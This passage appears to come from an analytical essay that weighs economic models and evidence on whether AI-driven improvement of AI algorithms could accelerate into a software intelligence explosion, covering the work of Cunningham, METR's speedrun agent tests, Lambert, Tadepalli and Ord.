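If efficiency rises by 1%, capability rises by e₃%, which speeds up algorithmic improvement by e₂ × e₃%. The direct effect of higher efficiency adds another e₁%. For growth to accelerate, the total must exceed 1%, because improvements must now be 1% larger to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate.

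Suppose e₁ is 0.4, e₃ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. The outcome then depends on e₂:

| e₂ | Sum | Each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.07 times as long | 22 months |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | The same | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | 6.4 months |

The condition can also be written as e₂ × e₃ / (1 − e₁) > 1. If AI does all the research and the amount of research rises in proportion to A, the left side is Eth and Davidson's r. In general, though, full automation of research is neither necessary nor sufficient for the condition to hold.

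### What a scarce input does to the loop

The next version of the model adds experiment compute, inference compute and data. Experiment and inference compute, like human labour, help produce algorithmic improvements. Data and training compute help turn algorithms into capability. None of these inputs responds to AI progress in this version, so there is no new loop and the condition keeps its form. But the elasticities may now fall as one input becomes scarce.

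To continue the example, suppose that the rate of improvement depends on research effort, and that research effort is

1 / (0.7/C + 0.3/E)

where E is experiment compute. Both C and E start at 1, and E never changes. At first a 1% rise in capability adds 0.7% to research effort, but it adds less and less as experiments become the bottleneck.

| Capability, C | e₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
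| 1.5 | 0.61 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.59 |

Progress accelerates at first but begins to slow before capability has doubled. Measuring the loop at the start would correctly show that it was strong enough to accelerate progress, but not how soon that would end.

A shortage of people has the same effect if AI lacks a skill that research needs, such as judging which ideas to pursue. A shortage of data or training compute weakens e₃ instead, because better algorithms then add less to capability.

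Cunningham and colleagues also consider what happens if AI can improve only some of the algorithms. If training takes 100 units of compute, split equally between two processes, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55 units. Making that process a thousand times as efficient reduces the total only to about 50. They call the result a "growth spurt", and expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as with programs that run models, and less with new architectures.

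### Where the 15% and 9% figures come from

Cunningham and colleagues quantify this condition by measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues. They estimate that progress accelerates by itself only if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7.

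The 15% comes from two estimates. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers at leading companies and the stock of chips have each been growing about threefold a year too, so the return is 1.

The second is the effect of better algorithms on the index. Nobody observes this directly, so the paper uses the effect of training compute instead. This assumes that capability depends only on A × T, which scale-dependent gains would violate. Among existing models, 2.72 times as much compute goes with about 6.5 more points, so one point takes about 17% more compute or 17% better algorithms. With a return to research of 1, the extra point has to raise research effort by at least the same 17%. The paper gives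 this figure as 15% because it works in logarithms, and 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare 2026 with February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Evidence on whether AI sped up engineers in early 2025 was inconclusive, so they assume no speedup. In 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (the report on the model's tests) estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. The gain would have had to be almost 12-fold to reach the threshold.

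### How easily the result could change

The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the self-reported fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. Those smaller gains would imply 2% to 4% per point.

Research effort also includes compute for experiments, so engineers' productivity is only part of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises the total only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

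The threshold is also uncertain and could be below 9%. In the table, research inputs triple every year, and only the estimate of algorithmic progress changes.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

All four rates come from studies the paper cites. At the highest rate, Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI, a 9% gain per point would already be enough. But OpenAI has reported a steep rise in its use of AI for internal coding, so research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold.

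An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the first eight points had added 3.5% each and the last eight 15% each, the total would still be about fourfold, and the loop would now be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has grown, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

"The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement" also suggests estimating the effect from what companies spend on inference for research. If companies choose their inputs to minimise costs, the gain per point is roughly inference's share of research spending multiplied by a number that measures the value of better models relative to more copies. Older studies put that number between 0.15 and 0.3. A gain of 15% per point would therefore require inference to make up at least half of research spending, and a 10% share would give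 only 1.5% to 3%. No company publishes its share, and the older studies may not describe current models.

I would not put much weight on either headline figure. In a note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the economists who produced the figures, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Software that AI has improved on existing chips

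More direct evidence comes from cases where AI made software faster on existing hardware. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses Gemini models to write and revise programs, sped up an important program for training Gemini by 23%. It also found a better way to schedule computing jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. Google reported these figures itself, and *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites them.

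Both gains get more out of the same chips, but they are small compared with the usual pace of progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 0.7% gain takes a little over two days. The 23% gain applies to only one program. If that program took a tenth of the training time, the whole run would finish about 2% sooner.

Since 2019, the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level has fallen 700-fold, and people did nearly all the work. The best source on the later years is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set prediction error on eight H100 chips. In April, METR (2026) counted 77 successive records, which had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. The official history lists AI agents as contributors to four of the records, each alongside a human.

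Cunningham and Shetty put two of those four gains at about 1.2% and 0.9%. If the other two were similar, AI agents supplied a little over 1% of the doublings in the 31-fold speedup and less than 1% of those in the 700-fold speedup. This excludes any help human contributors got from ordinary coding assistants.

The 700-fold figure also overstates the improvement in algorithms as A usually measures it. According to METR, Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach both estimate that the number of calculations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which compounds to a factor of 27 to 41 over seven years. Most of the rest of Whitfill's figure would then come from making the same chips do more calculations per second, which has a limit. Gundlach adds, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, that some of the contest's tricks probably work only in small models.

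### Agents against human contributors

In July, METR (2026) tested what agents could do on the speedrun without human help. Each of six models started from the March 2026 record, with access to 32 H100s and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

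METR compared this with the cost of human work. It concluded that a 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the effort behind each record. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same speedup, and above which the person would achieve more. METR calculated a horizon of about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

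The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% speedup cost $1,000 for human workers to produce, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if it cost $10,000, it would be $14,400. The speedups themselves are more reliable, although the contest's maintainer, who described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs", would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's.

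Cunningham and Shetty explain the flattening returns by comparing an agent to a robot that picks apples but can reach only the lower branches. Suppose an agent can find at most 40% of the remaining improvements to a program. A first run might find 38% of them, and spending twice as much would raise that only to about 40%. A more capable model can reach higher branches, so each generation may bring another jump. Self-sustaining acceleration would require each jump to improve the next model by more than the previous jump did.

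In one version of the model, cheaper inference has its own feedback loop, since it lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues think METR's results show that this loop is weak now, because more agent effort soon stops helping. The loop through more capable models could still be strong.

METR's estimates of human effort suggest the opposite. As the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, each 1% speedup took about the same amount of labour. If that pattern held generally, ideas would not be getting harder to find, e₁ would be about 1, and almost any contribution from better AI would be enough for acceleration. METR doubts that the pattern holds over a wider range, and the estimates of hours rely on two people's memories and a language model's guesses.

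Agents are improving quickly at this kind of work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that leading models struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints. A year later, METR's agents found new improvements. Models newer than those METR tested do better still on a related contest about optimisers, the rules for adjusting a network's parameters. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap that the company's benchmark measures, compared with 39.4% for Opus 4.8.

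Anthropic reports an even steeper rise on its own training-code task, from a speedup of about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. This self-reported result can't be compared directly with METR's 1.5%, because a speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains. Cunningham and Shetty mention a benchmark task on which an agent achieved a 142-fold speedup by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard library. By contrast, dozens of people had already spent nearly two years removing waste from the speedrun code. Anthropic's result is good evidence that models have become better at optimising code, but it doesn't measure how much faster a company's real training runs have become.

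### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even large gains on such tasks may not make AI much more useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Of the two, only narrow capabilities affect whether algorithmic efficiency accelerates in their model. AI could therefore keep getting better at speeding up training code while improving only slowly at medicine or management.

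Broad capabilities accelerate as well only if better algorithms keep adding to them. Suppose the sum in the condition is 1.1, so efficiency accelerates. If each 1% rise in efficiency weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.2%, the sum for those capabilities is 0.9, and their growth slows. A shortage of data on practical work could weaken the effect in this way.

The speedrun and Anthropic's task test only some narrow capabilities. In both, the agent tries to improve a single number and can check its progress within minutes. Research on a leading model has many goals, and a mistake may show up only after an expensive training run. Evidence on broad effects is much less dramatic. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

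The separation isn't complete, though. An AI good only at optimising benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which could remove the data shortage that had kept progress narrow.

### What companies report about their own pace

Companies have better evidence than outsiders about how much AI speeds up their research, but they choose what to publish. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. A more relevant test compared the decisions of Anthropic's models with those of human researchers during AI research. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But only 4 of the 18 people surveyed for its system card thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after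 three months of work on its scaffolding.

Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Individual engineers could still have made large gains, because their work is only part of the research effort. A doubled pace wouldn't prove that the loop was self-sustaining, since a company could double its pace once and then stay there. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much each further gain in capability adds to the pace.

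### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI now helps improve AI but expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that friction will absorb much of the gain from each round of improvement.

Part of his argument is that AI can automate only a narrow range of work. Agents are good at improving one score, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together without making the model worse at something else. He recalls that "AutoML", the automated search for better architectures and settings, generated enthusiasm during his doctorate but never changed his job.

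Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas, and somebody has to direct the agents. A researcher may get a lot out of three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that can't run in parallel limits the total speedup. If a tenth of research has to proceed at its old pace, no number of agents can make the whole more than ten times as fast. People will also still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute.

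These frictions are plausible, and METR's flattening returns support the second. But they don't settle whether progress accelerates. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, friction lowers the elasticities, but the loop can lose a lot in each round and still exceed the threshold. Lambert doesn't estimate these losses. His argument about supervision is also strongest while people assign the tasks. If AI learned to choose worthwhile research and direct other agents, less of the work would have to wait for people, and Amdahl's law would limit the speedup less.

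## Tadepalli's model (2026): efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Amdahl's law puts a fixed limit on the speed of research only while people keep doing a fixed part of it. If AI takes over more of the work each year, the limit rises. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, distinguishes AI taking over more of the work from AI becoming more efficient at the work it can already do. He finds that a software intelligence explosion requires both to happen fast enough, and that extra speed in one can't make up for too little in the other.

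### What the model holds fixed

Tadepalli fixes the number of human researchers and the stock of chips, because he thinks compute is unlikely to join the feedback loop over the short periods that matter for an explosion. By compute he means inference compute, which runs the automated researchers. Training and experiment compute don't appear in his equations, so a shortage of either can't slow progress in the model. He calls experiment compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks and describes his model as a theory of what AI labour can contribute. Even if his conditions hold, a shortage of experiment compute could prevent an explosion, a possibility Whitfill and Wu investigated.

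Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability because Jones's equation treats all research as one quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. For example, the equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

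Tadepalli divides research into many tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share α, which he calls capability. Efficiency is how much useful work a unit of compute produces on the tasks AI can do. Multiplying efficiency by the stock of chips gives the supply of AI labour, X, in units of human researchers.

These definitions differ from ordinary usage. If a model starts writing better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts that as a gain in efficiency, because he assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within a task. He counts a gain in capability only when the model can do a new task. He admits that his objection to the standard model still applies within each task, though he finds the assumption easier to accept there.

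### How each kind of progress stalls alone

The tasks are complements, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1. When L human researchers do only the tasks that AI can't, research effort is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Research effort can't exceed either L + X, the total supply of labour, or L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), the amount possible with unlimited AI labour. The table applies these formulas with σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline, and gives research effort as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone.

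| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 | About 134,000 |

In the top row, only efficiency improves. A hundredfold increase in AI labour raises research effort only from 4.3 to 5.8, because people still do half the tasks. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the activities that improve most slowly come to dominate total cost.

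In the first column of results, capability improves while efficiency stays fixed. Raising the automated share of tasks from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing, because the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. Higher efficiency would let the company run more AI researchers on its chips, so Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth.

His conditions concern acceleration that continues indefinitely. Even if a condition fails, one kind of progress can still produce a large temporary acceleration. For example, if a company already has 1,000 times as much AI labour as human labour, raising the automated share from 50% to 90% increases research effort 36-fold with no gain in efficiency.

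### The two conditions

Efficiency improves fast enough if

r_E = g_ν / g_R > 1

and capability improves fast enough if

r_C = (k × s × g_h) / ((1−σ) × g_R) > 1

Each g is a continuously compounded growth rate per year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| g_ν | Growth of efficiency on a fixed set of tasks | 0.92 (2.5-fold a year) | 0.42–2.02 |
| g_R | Growth of research input | 0.86 (2.4-fold a year) | 0.64–1.15 |
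| g_h | Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 (6.9-fold a year) | 1.57–2.36 |
| s | Share of time-horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| k | How steeply the amount of research work falls as tasks get longer | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

With the baseline values,

r_E = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) = 1.163 / 0.335 = 3.47

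Tadepalli reports 3.45 for the second, which is what the formula gives before rounding the inputs.

The efficiency return, r_E, is Eth and Davidson's r applied to the cost of running models. With r_E at 1.07, doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and efficiency must more than double for progress to accelerate. The same doubling of research divides the share of tasks that only people can do by about 2.5. Because those tasks limit the rest of the research, the most research possible with unlimited AI labour rises about 11-fold. Capability therefore seems to meet its condition by a wide margin, while efficiency barely does.

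### From task lengths to automated research

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the automated share from the time horizon. He measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, and assumes that AI can do every task up to some length and none beyond it. METR (2026) found that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. To convert the time horizon into a share of research, he also needs to know how much research time goes into tasks of each length.

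Tadepalli assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the share of working hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). With k at 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. If 100 hours of work are in tasks too long for AI, one doubling leaves 40 hours and a second leaves 16.

The value of k comes from 96 METR tasks that people completed under timed conditions. Only 15 took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5, so the sample contains nothing as long as a research project that takes weeks or months. The estimate of k also rises with the minimum task length used in the fit, from 0.52 for tasks over one hour to 0.73 for tasks over two and 1.31 for tasks over four. If the lengths followed a Pareto distribution, the estimate would stay about the same.

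The capability condition still holds under many such errors. With the other inputs at their baselines, r_C stays above 1 unless k is below about 0.38. But two unfavourable values together can make the condition fail. If k is 0.52 and σ is 0, the low ends of their ranges, r_C is 0.53.

Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Choosing which project to pursue might take an expert an hour and still be harder for AI than twenty hours of programming. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that models did much worse on "messier", less structured tasks. METR rates its tasks on sixteen kinds of messiness, and no task has more than eight. Lower performance on messy work wouldn't change r_C if AI improved at it equally fast, because only the growth rate enters the formula. For the same reason, r_C isn't affected by time horizons being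 about five times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%.

A more direct measure suggests slower automation. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The remaining share therefore fell from 99% to 74%. At Tadepalli's baseline rate, including the contribution of growing compute, it would have fallen to about 35%.

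If software produced 46% of the slower decline, r_C would be just under 1. This figure isn't a fair replacement for his estimate, because his formula applies only once AI can do tasks longer than four hours, and Anthropic counts the work AI did, not all the work it could have done. The data are also only two readings from one company. Still, they make the wide margin on capability look less certain.

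### Where the efficiency rate comes from

The efficiency rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. The last column shows what r_E would be if Tadepalli had used each one alone.

| What the estimate measures | Yearly rate | Weight | r_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running language models at a fixed score | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train language models to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
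| Compute to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Language-model training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

Only the first concerns inference efficiency, the kind his model needs. It comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which tracked the cost of running GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, between April 2024 and November 2025. The paper used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the computing. The price of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounted for a factor of about 1.4, which left a factor of 3.22 for better algorithms, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

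This estimate depends heavily on which models are included. It uses 35 price observations and leaves out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. With all 72 observations of open-weight models, the yearly factor is 0.85, meaning the compute needed for a given score rose slightly. The smaller sample is more relevant because a company would choose the best models to do its research. However, 35 observations over nineteen months are weak evidence for an input with half the weight.

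The rate also varies with the score. With closed models included, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. If automated research requires abilities near the top of the scale, the 3.22-fold rate could be too low.

Research input is uncertain too. Tadepalli measures it by the growth of staff at leading AI companies since late 2022. If he also counted experiment compute, g_R would be about 1.15 and r_E would fall to 0.80. He mentions that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, and using that figure would raise r_E above 4. He also acknowledges a mismatch in the baseline, which compares staff growth over a few recent years with efficiency gains that three of the four sources measured over roughly a decade.

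### Rates from years of growing compute

Tadepalli uses rates from a period of growing compute to forecast what would happen if compute stopped growing. The price data may partly reflect that growth, because developers can use extra training compute to make a model cheaper to run, either by training a smaller model for longer or by having it imitate a larger one. He cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times as much training compute can save about tenfold on inference.

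If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and developers used all of the increase this way, inference would become 2.1 to 4.5 times cheaper each year without any better algorithm. Developers used much of the increase to make models more capable instead, so the real contribution was presumably smaller. Even a smaller contribution would matter, because r_E is only 7% above the threshold.

The image-classification estimate has a similar problem, because it is the nine-month doubling time that Davidson had already replaced with 16 months to allow for fixed hardware. Using 16 months in Tadepalli's average, with no other change, lowers r_E from 1.07 to 0.99.

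His fourth estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out all the gains from the transformer, even the compute it saves in small training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues calculated a 155-fold gain for 2017 to 2025 at a fixed 10^18 FLOP. That is a rate of about 0.63 a year, which would make r_E 0.73 with the same growth in research input.

Fixed compute might also slow the growth of capability if the 46% credited to software depended on growing experiment compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. In their forecast, the slowdown in compute growth that OpenAI projects delays a one-month time horizon, at 50% reliability, from 2029 to 2033. If they are right, fixed compute would slow capability growth much more.

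### The simulation

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from distributions based on the ranges above.

| Return | Baseline | Median | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, r_E | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability, r_C | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37%, only the capability condition failed in 7%, and both failed in the remaining 7%. The median capability return is well below its baseline mainly because the ranges for k and σ extend further below their baseline values than above them.

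Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the distributions to cover the published evidence and doesn't claim that they show how likely each value is. The evidence is noisy and comes from past AI development, so he thinks it can't support a precise probability even if the model is correct. The model also leaves out experiment compute.

Tadepalli puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining variance depends on how the inputs combine. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

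Tadepalli draws the inputs independently, reasoning that they come from unrelated data, but two pairs are related. The time-horizon trend and the distribution of task lengths both come from METR's tasks, and the efficiency rate and the software share both depend on how fast algorithms have improved. Still, if the efficiency return exceeds 1 in 56% of cases and the capability return does in 85%, both exceed 1 in 41% to 56% of cases, however the two returns are correlated. Correlations among the inputs to a single return could change the 56% and 85%, but errors in the input ranges are probably a larger problem.

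Tadepalli also suggests that a government trying to prevent an explosion should slow efficiency progress first, because in his model capping r_E at 1 would be enough however fast capability improved. At the baseline, this would take a reduction of about 6%. But the interval for r_E runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so a government couldn't tell whether a cap was unnecessary or would require cutting efficiency progress by more than half.

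### Constant returns and instant improvement

The conditions assume constant elasticities, meaning that each 1% advance in AI technology raises efficiency by a fixed percentage and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by a fixed percentage. The efficiency elasticity cannot stay constant as efficiency nears its ceiling. If r_E started at 1.07 and fell to zero by Davidson and Houlden's rule, with the ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, efficiency would improve only about fivefold before progress began to slow.

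In the equations, each improvement also speeds up research immediately. On this assumption, Tadepalli shows that whenever both returns exceed 1, AI technology reaches infinity by a finite date. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this result depends on the form of the equations. He considers the case where improvement comes in generations, so that each AI must be finished before it can help build the next.

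Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to the square of its current level. If growth is continuous, capability becomes infinite after one year. If a new model instead arrives once a year and adds the square of the previous model's capability, the sequence begins 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. Growth is still faster than exponential, but capability stays finite and only doubles in the first year.

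Ord proves that capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero fast enough. Halving the time with each generation is fast enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are not, because their sum grows without limit. Any minimum time for training or testing a model also prevents capability from reaching infinity by a finite date. Continuous equations can therefore greatly overstate the speed of a takeoff when a generation takes months.

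The same equations leave out two ways in which capability could contribute more. First, Kwa and colleagues point out that a fully general AI would have an infinite time horizon, so it could do tasks of any length. Second, Tadepalli's formula always leaves some tasks to people, and he says that full automation needs a different model. If people were no longer a bottleneck, the capability condition would disappear, but the efficiency condition would remain.

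AI might also become better than any person at research, for example at choosing which ideas to pursue. His model counts this improvement only as a gain in efficiency, and it may not show up in the price of reaching a fixed test score. Ord makes a related point about models in which AI gets more efficient but not more intelligent. He says they describe a "labour explosion" and give something like a lower bound, since an AI could also use its research to make itself more intelligent.

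### Comparison with earlier estimates of r

Tadepalli compares his efficiency return with earlier estimates, including one for computer chess by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

| Source | Central estimate | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mainly the cost of running language models |
| Eth and Davidson | None given | 1–4 | Several fields, before adjustments |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision, after adjustments |
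| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |

Most of the ranges include 1, but the estimates don't all measure the same thing. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 includes gains in capability, which Tadepalli treats as a separate condition, so it isn't directly comparable with his 1.07. He also makes none of the deductions that lowered their estimate from 4 to 1.2. Deductions in the same proportion would lower his efficiency return from 1.07 to about 0.3.
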